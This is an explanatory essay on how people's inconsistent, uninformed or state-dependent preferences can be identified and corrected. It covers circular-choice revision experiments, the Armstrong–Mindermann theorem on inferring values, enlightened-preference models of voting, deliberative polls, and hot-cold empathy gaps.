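On average, about 85% of participants wanted a given rule to choose for them. Participants who selected a rule then broke it about as often as people who had not selected it. The next table gives the percentage of conflicts that ended in each way. Independence, which is closely related to the sure-thing principle, is the rule that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery shouldn't change which of the two a person prefers.

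| Rule | Conflicts | Changed lotteries to fit the rule | Dropped the rule | Stood by both | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% | 12% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% | 3% |
| All six rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% | 3% |
| Reversed versions of the rules | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% | 11% |

People who made circular choices mostly wanted to resolve them. The last row checks whether participants were merely being obedient, using deliberately unappealing reversed rules, such as one that gives a person C over A because they chose A over B and B over C. Only about one participant in ten selected a given reversed rule, and when a conflict came up, they were more likely to drop the rule than to follow it.

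Even so, people changed their lotteries to fit an absurd rule in a fifth of cases. The check came out worse in an online version with 500 people, which tested only independence. Participants changed their lotteries to fit the reversed rule exactly as often as to fit the sensible one, 31% of the time. Those who did well on a test of reflective thinking were about as likely to drop the independence rule (30%) as to change their lotteries (27%), whereas low scorers changed their lotteries twice as often as they dropped the rule. If revising were a sign of careful thought, high scorers should have favored it more than low scorers did. The evidence that people want to obey independence is therefore much weaker than the evidence that they want to avoid circles.

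Some participants who kept both a rule and the choices that conflicted with it may just have been tired. In a version of the experiment where declining a rule cost a dollar, participants selected more rules and so faced more conflicts. They left 33% of their first conflicts unresolved and 65% of their last.

These figures don't show where people break a circle. Nielsen and Rehbeck had picked lotteries to produce as many violations as possible, so they did not try to compare people's old choices with their new ones. One participant said that the inconsistent choices had been the most troubling to make, and that they had changed them all to match the rule. That fits the idea of giving up the weakest preference, but it is only one person's comment.

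### Which way people revise

Benjamin and colleagues asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical choices between safer and riskier retirement investments, then showed them where their answers conflicted. Students whose choices formed a circle were invited to rank the options or tick a box to refuse. Students who had answered the same question differently when it was displayed another way were asked whether it made sense to have different choices. The researchers also asked about pairs of answers that already agreed, to find out how often people change an answer merely because someone asks about it. Two to four weeks later, 237 of the students repeated the whole procedure.

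These 237 students agreed to rank the options in 73% of the circular choices they were shown. They made their answers consistent in 46% of the other conflicts, and changed only 1.9% of the answers that were already consistent. Their revisions tended towards riskier investments. In a statistical model of the data, this shift comes from fewer errors, with no change in the underlying attitude to risk. Most of the students seem to have been fairly tolerant of risk from the start, so their cautious answers were more often mistakes. The researchers were surprised to find no sign that students revised towards the answers they gave when the question was in its simplest form. So an AI could not simply ask the question in that form and treat the answer as the corrected one.

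Students who refused to put their circular choices in order most often said that they didn't know what they preferred (46%), while 15% said the options were equally good. Those who stood by two conflicting answers usually said that the situations really were different. The students never became more consistent on one principle of economic theory, that a choice at a later stage of the investment plan shouldn't depend on whether they had turned down a safe option to get there. They violated it 13.9% of the time at the beginning and 14.2% at the end. A person who expects to regret giving up the safe option may reasonably reject this principle.

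The evidence is mixed on whether reconsidering brought out preferences the students had all along, though Benjamin and colleagues lean toward thinking it did. Answers from the end of the two sessions matched each other a little better than answers from the beginning (72% against 68%), so students were not just changing answers at random. But when students gave a reason for changing an answer, 46% said they had made a mistake, and 38% said that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. The average number of circles per student, out of a possible three, fell from 1.1 to 0.1 during the first session but was back to 0.8 at the start of the second. Most students faced different sums of money by then, so they could not have reused their old rankings, but whatever they had learned about avoiding circles had largely worn off.

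### Counting only what is never contradicted

An AI could also decline to rank two options when a person's choices between them conflict. In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a cautious standard under which one option counts as better for a person than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available.

Suppose the woman looking for a flat sees all three on the same afternoon and takes A. This contradicts her earlier choice of C over A, so the method drops that comparison without reversing it. It keeps her choices of A over B and B over C, which nothing contradicts. A is then the only flat with nothing ranked above it.

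This works well as long as she chooses the same way each time she sees the same options. If she sees all three again the next day and takes B, her choice of A over B no longer counts either, and only B over C survives. For someone whose choices shift with mood, wording and the order of the viewings, almost no comparisons may soon survive. Bernheim and Rangel would let an analyst set aside a choice if there is separate evidence that the person misunderstood the options. More comparisons then survive, but someone has to judge which choices to set aside.

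### Preference purification

Many behavioural economists go further. They treat inconsistent choices as true preferences distorted by error, and try to recover what the person would choose with full attention, complete information and perfect self-control. In 2016, Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticized this practice, which they called preference purification. They argued that it assumes each person has an inner rational agent with orderly preferences, trapped in a psychological shell that causes mistakes. They saw no psychological evidence for such an agent.

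A diner might take cake when the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is. Even if the diner paid perfect attention and noticed everything on display, whatever was in front might still look the nicest. In that case, the diner has no preference between cake and fruit that is independent of how they are displayed.

Dietrich and colleagues, who include Sugden, similarly argue that to correct a three-way circle, an economist needs to find a mistake in how the person formed one particular preference, and can't find it from the circle alone. The woman with the three flats made no mistake in her comparisons. If she had preferred C to A only because she misread a bus timetable, the repair would be easy, but it would be a factual correction like those in the previous two sections.

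The revision experiments answer part of this criticism. When students rank their options after seeing that their choices were circular, they purify their own preferences by their own standards. An economist or an AI that has only the original choices can't claim the same authority for its repair.

### One set of choices, many possible values

Even a very capable AI cannot work out from behaviour alone which of a person's choices were mistakes, however much behaviour it observes. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved this in 2018 in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Their paper divides a person into a reward function, which scores each outcome by how much the person values it, and a planner, which turns those values into actions, with all the person's biases. An observer sees only the actions, and for any reward function there is some planner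 that would produce exactly those actions.

Take someone who always picks tea over coffee.

| Reward | Planner | What the person picks | What a helper should bring |
|---|---|---|---|
| R: tea 1, coffee 0 | Rational: picks the highest score | Tea | Tea |
| Minus R: tea −1, coffee 0 | Anti-rational: picks the lowest score | Tea | Coffee |
| Tea 0, coffee 0 | Reflex: picks tea regardless of score | Tea | Either |

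All three descriptions predict that the person will pick tea every time, so watching more of their choices will never show which description is right, even though each implies a completely different way to help. The woman's circular choices between flats are a milder case of the same problem. They fit the ranking A, B, C if she slipped when choosing between C and A, and they fit the other two rankings if she slipped in a different choice.

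Armstrong and Mindermann showed that choosing the simplest theory that fits the data, as scientists usually do, doesn't help here. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Turning the rational description into the anti-rational one takes little more than two minus signs, so their programs are almost the same length. A believable description of a human being, with real values and familiar biases, will probably need a longer program than either.

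Nobody seriously thinks the tea drinker longs for coffee. People understand one another because they assume that others are roughly rational, that a groan expresses pain, and that someone who says they regret a choice usually does. The theorem is consistent with all of this, but it implies that an AI must get such assumptions from somewhere other than the behaviour it is trying to interpret.

Armstrong's own proposal, set out in a 2019 research agenda, takes as many of them as possible from the person concerned. The AI would start from the small comparisons people make when they imagine different situations, and combine these into a single set of values using meta-preferences, which are people's preferences about their own preferences (including second-order desires) and about how to settle conflicts between them. If the woman thinks that the journey to work should decide difficult cases,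 her ranking is C, A, B, and the AI would have her own reason for reversing her choice of B over C.

But she may also think that she ought to live cheaply, which gives A, B, C. Meta-preferences can conflict just as ordinary ones do, and a person may have no further preference about how to settle the conflict. Many people will have no view until asked, and the wording of the question may then shape it. When the person's own standards don't settle the conflict, the AI has to use a default that its designers chose. The theorem also applies to meta-preferences, since what people say about their preferences is more behaviour. An AI must assume that such statements are mostly sincere and well informed, which is reasonable but can't be learned from the statements themselves.

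### Circular pizza

Yudkowsky takes a more relaxed view of circular preferences in Arbital's entry on coherent extrapolated volition. He imagines someone who prefers onions to pineapple on their pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions, and asks how a friend could help. The friend could offer all three toppings at once and bring whichever the person picks. Someone who could measure the person's enjoyment of each pizza could bring the one they enjoy most. The friend could also let the person choose their own toppings and focus on making sure the pizza isn't poisoned. A clever enough helper could work out what the person would ask for after learning that their preferences were circular.

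Offering all three toppings at once supplies the extra choice that Bernheim and Rangel's method needs. Measuring enjoyment breaks the tie with something other than preference, and Yudkowsky limits its use. Bringing pepperoni to a vegetarian because they would like the taste would not be helpful. Neither would bringing the friend's own favourite, green peppers, which the person likes less than any of the three, or refusing to deal with anyone whose preferences are circular. Circular preferences among three toppings leave nearly everything else the person wants intact, including the wish not to be poisoned.

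The deepest idealization is to work out what the person would ask for after an explanation. Yudkowsky says the helper should use one of the other methods if the answer varies wildly with how the helper explains the circle, much as the order of arguments can sway moral reflection. Otherwise, as with the wording of medical risks, the helper would be choosing the answer by choosing the explanation. Using another method does little harm with pizza, since a disappointing one is gone in twenty minutes. The woman with the three flats is about to sign a lease for a year, so an AI acting for her should at least show her the circle first.

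## Estimating what an informed public would want

Someone renting a flat for one woman can point out that her preferences are circular and wait for her answer, but nobody can consult a whole electorate this way before every vote. Most voters also know little about politics. Since the 1990s, political scientists have therefore used statistics to estimate what voters would want if they were informed, without actually informing them. They call these estimates enlightened or fully informed preferences.

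### How the estimate works

The best-known version is a 1996 study of US presidential elections by the political scientist Larry Bartels. As he explains in *How smart is the American voter?*, he wanted to know how closely people's votes matched those they would have cast if "fully informed". Scott Althaus later applied a similar method to opinions on policy.

The researcher starts with a survey that records people's opinions, personal characteristics and political knowledge. Althaus measured knowledge with quiz questions such as who holds which office, while Bartels used interviewers' ratings. The researcher then fits an equation that predicts an opinion from knowledge, personal characteristics and the interactions between them, so that the effect of knowledge can differ in direction from group to group. Finally, the researcher sets everyone's knowledge to the maximum, keeps everything else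 the same, and predicts the opinions again.

Suppose a town asks its residents whether they support a new tram line. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) K is the share of quiz questions a resident gets right, and R is 1 for renters and 0 for homeowners. The survey yields this equation:

probability of support = 0.30 + 0.40K + 0.20R − 0.50(K × R)

For owners, this reduces to 0.30 + 0.40K, so support rises with knowledge. For renters, it reduces to 0.50 − 0.10K, so support falls slightly.

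| | Share of town | Average K | Support now | Support if K = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | 60% | 0.5 | 50% | 70% |
| Renters | 40% | 0.4 | 46% | 40% |
| Everyone | 100% | 0.46 | 48.4% | 58% |

Support for the tram line rises from just under half to a clear majority. Polling only the residents with full marks would give a different answer, because owners know more on average and would be over-represented. The model instead compares well-informed renters with other renters. Real studies use a curve rather than a straight line to keep every probability between 0 and 1.

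### How far opinion moves

Althaus found that informed Americans would be less conservative on social, environmental and equal-rights questions, but more conservative on morality and the limits of government. On foreign policy, they would be both more dovish and more interventionist. *The case for modelled democracy* (Ahlstrom-Vij, 2022) reports an average shift of 6.5 percentage points in collective opinion and an average individual shift of 12.8. Collective shifts are smaller because individual shifts in opposite directions cancel out, as those of the owners and renters partly do in the tram example.

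Ahlstrom-Vij also modelled the UK's 2016 referendum on EU membership, using a 2017 survey. The table shows his result alongside simulations by Bartels, by André Blais and colleagues in Canada, by Henrik Oscarsson in Sweden, and by Yosef Bhatti for the European Parliament.

| Votes simulated | Researcher | Effect of full information |
|---|---|---|
| Six US presidential elections | Bartels | Incumbents lose almost 5 points and Democrats almost 2; no winner changes |
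| Six Canadian elections | Blais and colleagues | 2.3 points on average across parties; one outcome probably changes |
| Six Swedish elections | Oscarsson | Parties of the right gain 2.7 points on average; two outcomes probably change |
| Three European Parliament elections | Bhatti | 3.5 points on average across parties; more than 10 in two cases |
| UK referendum on EU membership | Ahlstrom-Vij | Remain rises from 49.4% to 54.5% of the sample |

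These effects are modest but large enough to decide a close vote. The estimates also depend on the assumption that the parties would have offered the same policies to a better-informed public, which is unlikely.

### Does knowledge cause the difference?

People who do well on political quizzes tend to be older, richer, more educated and male. The models adjust for such differences, but well-informed people may also differ in ways the survey did not record, such as temperament or upbringing. In that case, the estimate of what people would think if everyone had the maximum knowledge partly reflects those traits as well.

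A better statistical fit is weak evidence against this worry. In three of the five US presidential elections from 1992 to 2008, a model of this type improved significantly when the number of adults in the respondent's household was used in place of knowledge, even though living with more adults presumably doesn't make anyone better informed.

The philosopher David Estlund raised a version of the objection, worrying that unknown biases might accompany education. Ahlstrom-Vij replies that if critics can name a trait missing from the model, researchers should build a better one. Critics who say only that some unknown bias is possible are, in Ahlstrom-Vij's view, demanding a certainty that no ordinary election could provide either.

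This is a good answer to the mere possibility of bias, but his own checks reveal a more specific problem. When he added a measure of authoritarian attitudes to the referendum model, the gain for Remain fell from 5.1 points to 2.5. When he took out party identity and union membership instead, it rose to 6.3. He stresses that all three models favour Remain and suggests averaging several reasonable models. But adding one trait roughly halved the gain, so adding another might remove much of what is left.

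He leaves authoritarianism out of his main model because becoming informed early in life may affect whether a person develops an authoritarian disposition. Holding that disposition fixed would hide part of the effect of knowledge. The modeler must then decide which of a person's traits would stay the same if they knew more, since a better-informed voter might have grown up less authoritarian, which is a change in more than factual beliefs.

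His guide to the method, *Modeling information effects in R with the informationeffects package*, adds a safeguard by weighting respondents so that informed and uninformed people match on age, gender, education and income, much as they would in a randomized trial. But the weights can balance only traits that the survey measured.

The quiz also makes the result hard to interpret. In *Political Knowledge* (2024), Ahlstrom-Vij compares it to a medical test, because the answers are a sign of wider knowledge. Voters don't need to know that the House of Commons has more than a hundred members, but people who follow politics usually know it. This is a fair defence of a short quiz, but it also means that teaching someone the answers wouldn't give them that wider knowledge. The model has to estimate the views of a person who has followed politics for years, which goes well beyond correcting a false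 belief.

Experiments with specific facts avoid much of this difficulty because researchers randomly choose who receives the facts. In *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences*, Gilens (2001) used surveys and randomized experiments and found that facts such as whether crime is rising or falling, or the share of the US budget spent on foreign aid, significantly affected people's political judgments. Tests of general knowledge did not adequately capture this effect.

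Other studies found that facts had less influence. *Before and After* (Duffy and Cole, 2005) describes a British poll that quizzed people on public issues and then gave them the right answers. Only around a fifth of those who had been wrong were prepared to change their views. *Public Support for Environmental Regulation* (2025) reports an experiment in which information about an environmental law clearly improved people's knowledge of it but had no effect on their attitudes or behaviour. People can be wrong about a policy but hold their opinion of it for other reasons.

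### Informing a sample of the public

The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll, in which researchers inform real people and then ask for their views instead of imputing them. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes a large one, America in One Room. In September 2019, 526 registered voters from across the United States spent a long weekend in Dallas discussing 47 policy proposals. They read balanced briefings, talked in moderated groups of about 13 and questioned experts who disagreed with one another. They privately rated each proposal before and after the event, from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favor). A control group of 844 people answered the same questions without taking part, and their views changed very little.

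Republicans and Democrats were sharply divided on 26 of the proposals at first. They moved closer together on 22 of these, and the change was statistically significant on 19. The table gives average ratings for a few of the 26.

| Proposal | Republicans before → after | Democrats before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 7.1 → 4.7 | 3.3 → 2.4 |
| Continue protecting people brought to the US illegally as children | 4.6 → 6.1 | 8.7 → 9.3 |
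| Issue more visas for low-skilled workers | 4.5 → 6.4 | 7.3 → 8.2 |
| Commit to the Paris climate agreement | 3.7 → 4.5 | 8.9 → 9.1 |
| Require zero-emission cars, trucks and buses | 3.3 → 3.2 | 6.9 → 6.1 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 3.5 → 3.0 | 8.1 → 7.9 |

Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%. The change in both parties' views on the Green New Deal was small enough to be due to chance.

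According to PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022), participants eventually went back to their old views, although they were more likely to take part in civic life in the long run. Perhaps they forgot the arguments, which would be a reason to treat the opinions they held on Sunday afternoon as their informed preferences. Or perhaps the friendly atmosphere in Dallas had swayed them and the effect wore off, which would be a reason to use the views they returned to instead.

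### Where the two methods disagree

Sturgis (2003), in *Knowledge and collective preferences*, compared statistical estimates with the results of deliberative polling for the same people. Under both methods, being better informed strongly affected individuals' opinions. Sturgis also found that some of these changes cancelled out across the public.

The two methods give different pictures of party divisions. Ahlstrom-Vij accepts that better-informed people disagree more along party lines, and he doesn't want the model to remove that division. He thinks informed voters rely on politicians and commentators they trust to find policies that fit their own values. An estimate based on such voters may predict an informed public that is more divided by party, whereas the informed people in Dallas became less divided on most of the disputed issues.

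A likely reason is that the two groups became informed in different ways. Well-informed survey respondents have often followed partisan news for years, while the Dallas participants spent four days with balanced briefings and political opponents. Fishkin and colleagues say that when earlier deliberative polls separated the effects of each part of the process, information alone produced little or no change. A deliberative poll also changes whom people talk to and which arguments they hear, so it idealizes their views more than a leaflet of facts would.

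Ahlstrom-Vij thinks a weekend is too short to become informed, because being informed includes habits of thought and background knowledge that take longer to acquire. That may be true, but the participants in Dallas could at least say what they thought after hearing the arguments, whereas the model's voters never hear any.

### Simulated citizens

A language model can combine the two approaches. A researcher gives it a description of a person and some information, then asks how that person would respond. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues tested whether a model could predict people's answers from a description of them, using two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans. A model given a person's transcript matched that person's answers to a standard social survey about 69% of the time. The model did fairly well, since participants who retook the survey two weeks later matched their own earlier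 answers about 81% of the time. But it was predicting opinions that people already held, and the study did not test whether it could predict how new information would change them.

Simulating an informed citizen also requires predicting how information would change their mind. Luke Hewitt and colleagues reported in 2024 that the effects GPT-4, now several generations old, predicted for 70 American survey experiments had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects. Those were average effects across groups, and an average can be right even when many predictions about individuals are wrong.

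*Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) uses language models to replicate experiments on how people's motives affect their response to information. In one of the original studies, from 2015, Toby Bolsen and James Druckman asked people about fracking and carbon nanotubes. Scientific information could raise support for these technologies, and politicized information could lower it. Warnings, corrections and prompts to be accurate helped restore it. Anyone simulating an informed citizen therefore has to specify both the facts the citizen learns and the other messages they hear.

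AI used in polling also has a problem with new issues. It learns from past human data, so it can miss preferences that people have not yet revealed, according to an argument summarized by The Living Library. A deliberative poll can discover such preferences because its participants may say something nobody predicted.

### Patients who cannot answer

When a patient is unconscious, doctors sometimes have to predict what the patient would want, usually by asking relatives. In a 2006 review, David Shalowitz and colleagues found that such stand-ins correctly predicted patients' wishes about 68% of the time. Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor in 2014, which would estimate a patient's wishes from those of similar people. Brian Earp and colleagues suggested in 2024 that a language model could make the prediction from the patient's own writings and other personal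 records.

A high accuracy figure for such a tool could be misleading. If 80% of people would refuse a treatment, a program that always predicts refusal will be right 80% of the time and wrong about everyone who wants it. Researchers also usually have to check predictions against what people say they would want in hypothetical illnesses. The dementia video trial suggested that those answers may be partly guesses, so it would be better to test the tool against answers people give after learning what the condition is like.

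### Asking what would change someone's mind

If people can still answer, an interviewer could ask them what they would prefer if one of their beliefs were false. In Ahlstrom-Vij's guide, Bob wants less immigration because he believes it hurts the economy. The interviewer could ask whether he would still want less immigration if it turned out to help the economy. If he says yes, correcting the belief probably won't change his preference. If he says no, his preference depends on a factual question worth investigating.

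An advantage of this over the statistical method is that Bob himself says how his beliefs and wants are connected, so the interviewer doesn't need to assume that he would think like other men of his age and income. But the interviewer has to pick the right belief to ask about, and Kazeev and Phan are right that Bob's existing opinions may distort his answer. He may insist that nothing would change his mind, or fail to foresee what would. Researchers could measure this distortion by asking half of a sample the hypothetical question and giving the other half the actual evidence. If the two halves gave similar answers, the cheaper hypothetical question would be a reasonable substitute for informing people.

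### Acting on preferences that nobody has confirmed

Ahlstrom-Vij proposes going beyond estimating opinion to a "modelled democracy", in which voters would give in-depth interviews and a model of their informed preferences would determine the election result. He also built an online tool, which he presents in Cardiff University's *How to vote well* (2019), to estimate how individual British voters would vote if fully informed. He recommends it partly because becoming informed takes so much time.

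He defends this with an argument from regret. Someone who backs a policy because of a false belief, and later learns the truth, may say they never really wanted it. They feel worse about their own vote than about a stranger's identical one, which suggests to him that they acted against a preference they had all along. This is plausible when a voter recognizes a particular mistake, but the model only shows that people with the voter's characteristics tend to vote differently when they score well on a quiz. Because it doesn't identify a particular mistake, the voter can't dispute having made it.

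The economist Bryan Caplan, who has used the method, raises a related problem in Bet On It's *Extending the Enlightened Preference Approach*. A policy applies to everyone, so it may be enough to know how information would change the overall distribution of opinion. But purchases are individual, and some people wouldn't change theirs however much they learned. The variation a model leaves unexplained, called the error term, may partly consist of personal preferences. In the tram example, the model gives every fully informed renter a 40% chance of supporting the line, but doesn't identify which renters would support it.

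Whoever builds the model also gains influence over the result. A reader of the Cardiff article warned of "conceptual gerrymandering", in which a designer tries thousands of ways of grouping voters and keeps the one that produces the designer's preferred winner. A helper may also have a less obvious bias. *Knowledge and Freedom* (2024) sets out a theory of people who make decisions for others. It points out that these people can benefit from another person's mistake when it leads towards the option they favour, which gives them less reason to correct it.

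*Which choices merit deference* argues that the choices a person confirms are a better guide to their welfare than choices that merely stay the same across contexts. A person can confirm an imputed preference only if someone shows it to them, along with the facts that are supposed to support it. Ahlstrom-Vij thinks voters would accept modelled democracy because the interviews would make them feel heard, but people can feel heard and still be unable to correct the conclusions drawn from what they said.

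He limits the method to politics because votes affect other people. Choices about whom to marry or which career to pursue mainly affect the person making them, and he thinks they deserve more protection from interference. His argument therefore gives little support for a personal AI assistant acting on imputed preferences in its user's private decisions.

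## Choices made calmly and choices made in pain, hunger or desire

What a person wants can change even when they learn nothing new about the options. A woman in labour may know no more about epidurals than she did a month earlier and still want something different. Christensen-Szalanski (1984), in *Discount Functions and the Measurement of Patients' Values*, asked 18 women how much they wanted to avoid pain and how much they wanted to avoid anaesthesia. He asked them roughly a month before the birth, at several stages of labour, and again a month afterwards.

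Before the birth and in early labour, the women tended to prefer to avoid anaesthesia. In active labour, when the contractions were strong, avoiding pain mattered more to them. A month after the birth, their preferences had moved back towards avoiding anaesthesia.

Eighteen women are too few to show how common such reversals are. But the return to the earlier preference is hard to explain as learning, because a woman who had discovered how much labour hurts should have kept her new preference. Christensen-Szalanski attributed the changes to discounting, the tendency to give more weight to an outcome as it gets closer. On that account, some of the change should have come in early labour, when severe pain was only hours away, but it came with the pain itself.

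Suppose a woman's birth plan rules out an epidural, and in active labour she asks for one. She had time to reflect on the plan, and she will probably agree with it again in a month. That later agreement adds little independent evidence against her request, because she is comfortable both times. She feels the pain in question only during labour. A month later, she may still prefer to avoid anaesthesia without regretting that she had it.

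### Hot and cold states

The economist George Loewenstein gave an early general account of how hunger, pain, craving and other bodily states drive choices in *Out of Control* (1996). Psychologists call such states hot, and calm or satisfied ones cold. A hot-cold empathy gap is a person's failure, while in one state, to appreciate what they will want in the other. In a cold-to-hot gap, someone who has just eaten a huge dinner says they will skip breakfast, then wakes up hungry and eats it. In a hot-to-cold gap, a ravenous diner orders more than they can eat.

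Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, tested both directions with 200 employees in Amsterdam. They asked each person to choose a free snack to receive a week later, either just after lunch or late in the afternoon. Some people chose when they had just eaten and others when they were probably hungry, though the researchers inferred hunger from the time of day and did not measure it. The snacks were apples, bananas, crisps, coated nuts and chocolate bars. The table gives the percentage who chose an unhealthy snack.

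| State when choosing | Snack to arrive when hungry | Snack to arrive when full |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | 78% | 42% |
| Full | 56% | 26% |

People allowed for their future appetite, as a comparison along each row shows, but not enough. People who were hungry when they chose were more likely to pick junk food than people who had just eaten, by 22 percentage points among those who would be hungry when the snack came and by 16 points among those who would be full.

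A later experiment, reported in Fisher and Rangel's *Symmetry in Cold-to-Hot and Hot-to-Cold Valuation Gaps* (2014), found that hungry people bid 20 cents too much for a snack they would eat when full, and full people bid 19 cents too little for one they would eat when hungry. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Our Estimates of Food Value Run "Hot" and "Cold"*, the errors came from misjudging how good the food would taste, and its healthiness seemed to play no part.

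### Sexual arousal

The best-known study of a more intense state, sexual arousal, is also one of the weaker ones. In *The Heat of the Moment*, Ariely and Loewenstein (2006) asked 35 male students at Berkeley questions about sex, which they answered on a laptop using a scale from 0 (no) to 100 (yes). The men answered either in their ordinary state or while masturbating to erotic pictures, and 24 of them did both, on different days.

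| Question | Not aroused | Aroused |
|---|---|---|
| Would you always use a condom with a new partner whose sexual history you didn't know? | 88 | 69 |
| Would you use a condom even if she might change her mind while you fetched it? | 86 | 60 |
| Would you keep trying to have sex after your date says "no"? | 20 | 45 |
| Can a woman still get pregnant if you pull out before you ejaculate? | 92 | 92 |

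Arousal did not change what the men knew about the risk of pregnancy, but it made them less willing to take precautions. Telling them more about the risk would therefore have done little. However, the questions were hypothetical. Ariely and Loewenstein say they could not tell whether the aroused or unaroused answers better predicted what the men would do, though they suspect the aroused ones did.

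Imhoff and Schmidt, in *Sexual Disinhibition under Sexual Arousal*, point out that the aroused men had a harder task because they had to switch between pictures, questions and a scale for rating their arousal. Some may have answered carelessly, which would push low scores towards the middle. Imhoff and Schmidt therefore ran two laboratory experiments, with 84 and 86 participants, in which men and women listened to erotic or neutral stories. Arousal again raised both sexes' estimates of how likely they were to engage in disinhibited sexual behaviour. It had no effect on their answers about other kinds of disinhibited behaviour, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation.

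But they left out the questions about coercion, where the evidence is weaker. Crosby, Buss and colleagues (2021), in *Sex, sexual arousal, and sexual decision making*, asked 140 men and women those questions after either an erotic film or a nature film. Willingness to coerce was 2.7 points lower after the erotic film (95% confidence interval from 7.2 points lower to 1.7 points higher). Among the Berkeley students it had risen by 15 to 25 points, although the film aroused people only moderately. Viewers who became more aroused did report more willingness to coerce, but they may have differed from the others beforehand. *Love on the Brain*, a thesis from Victoria University of Wellington, also found a smaller effect of arousal on sexual decisions than the original study had. The effect on sexual interest and caution is probably real, but the original estimate of its size is unreliable.

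### A formula for the error

Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (2003), proposed a simple model of these gaps. Utility here means how much a person values something in a given state. The person knows which way their tastes will change but underestimates how far, so their forecast falls between their future tastes and their present ones:

predicted utility = (1 − a) × utility in the future state + a × utility in the present state

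The forecast is correct if a is 0, while an a of 1 means the person expects to feel exactly as they do now. The snack experiment gives a rough estimate of a, if the share of people choosing junk food can stand in for how much they value it. Their choices should have differed by 52 points between hunger and fullness (78% against 26%), so the errors of 22 and 16 points imply values of a of about 0.4 and 0.3.

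Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman is looking at a tent on a sunny Saturday in June. The tent costs £250 and will last for 100 days of use. Averaged over all weathers and moods, a day with the tent is worth £2 to her, so the tent is worth £200 and she shouldn't buy it. Today, though, a day with it seems worth £4. If a is 0.4, she predicts an average daily value of 0.6 × £2 + 0.4 × £4 = £2.80, or £280 in total, and buys it. On a wet Saturday, when camping seems worth nothing, she would predict £1.20 a day and not buy it. Loewenstein and colleagues note that buying is usually easier than returning, so a person who visits the shop often enough will tend to buy too much.

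A helper who knew her average could correct this without having an opinion about camping, and a helper who didn't know it could ask her again on a few other days. The formula simplifies how people behave, as its inventors acknowledge. It uses a single value of a for every state, which implies that people are exactly as bad at imagining cocaine addiction as at imagining thirst. It also assumes that people are unaware of their bias, but many shoppers know not to go to the supermarket hungry.

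### The cool hour

Moral philosophers have long trusted calm judgment. The English clergyman Joseph Butler wrote in a sermon published in 1726 that when we sit down "in a cool hour", we can justify a pursuit to ourselves only once we are convinced that it will serve our happiness, or at least not harm it. In *The Methods of Ethics*, Henry Sidgwick considered defining a person's good as what they would now desire if they accurately foresaw and adequately imagined every consequence of their options. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly and vividly pictures the relevant facts at appropriate times.

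It makes sense to trust calm choices more, because strong feelings narrow attention to whatever would relieve them, while a calm person can consider next year as well as the next ten minutes. But Sidgwick and Brandt ask for much more than calm. They also want the person to imagine the consequences properly, and people find that difficult when they are calm.

Calm people make predictable mistakes about how they will feel in another state. Smokers who were not craving a cigarette underpredicted how much they would value smoking at a later session, according to BehavioralEconomics.com's entry *hot cold empathy gap*. In *Failures in Forecasting*, Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch (2023) paid people to do a tedious task. Workers who had done only five rounds overestimated by about 30% how willing they would be to continue after twenty. Predictions can also be too pessimistic. In one study that Loewenstein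 and colleagues review, healthy people guessed that life on dialysis would rate 0.39 on a scale from 0 (as bad as death) to 1 (perfect health), while dialysis patients rated it at 0.56.

Calm people may also lack a feeling that would help them recognize what matters. Someone who finds a lump and feels no fear may put off seeing a doctor for months. Denny, torn between a grand piano and a donation, needed to picture the lives at stake more vividly, and calming him would not have helped him do that.

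I would trust the calm self least about pain. Much of what is bad about pain is how it feels at the time, and someone who is comfortable can easily treat an hour of it as minor in the context of a long life. Helpers have the same problem, perhaps to a greater degree. *Changing Places* (Van Boven, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2013) describes imagining another person's feelings as two judgments, first about how the situation would affect oneself and then about how similar the other person is. An error in the first carries over to the prediction about the other person. In Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch's experiment, fresh participants overestimated tired workers' willingness to continue by about 50%, compared with the 30% error people made about themselves. A rested midwife could make the same mistake about a woman who has been in labour since the previous evening.

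People who choose calmly are still influenced by others. *Childbirth preferences and related fears* compared pregnant women in Norway and Israel, and found that 23% of the Norwegians and 74% of the Israelis preferred an epidural. The wording may explain part of the gap, since the Norwegian survey asked women whether they would rather have one and the Israeli survey asked whether they had considered choosing one. But local custom probably explains some of it too, and a woman can be calm when she considers the choice and still be influenced by that custom.

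### Remembering the heat, or averaging over it

Someone who favours calm choices can reply that the person should decide calmly but with a vivid memory of the pain, hunger or desire. A woman who has given birth before could reread what she wrote during labour, or watch a recording of herself. This resembles the dementia video, except that she can check what she reads or sees against her own experience.

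Memories of states like pain and hunger lose their force quickly. The Decision Lab's *The Empathy Gap* describes an experiment in which people named the payment they would want for enduring some pain. Those who had just felt a sample of the pain asked for more than anyone else, including people who had felt it a week earlier. Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch found that even very recent experience was not enough to keep people's guesses accurate. Participants who were fresh guessed accurately how willing other fresh workers would be to continue. Once they were tired, they lowered the same guesses by about 19% and became less accurate, although they had been fresh only a little earlier. So memory helps most when the experience is recent, and a recording or a note made at the time is probably better than memory alone.

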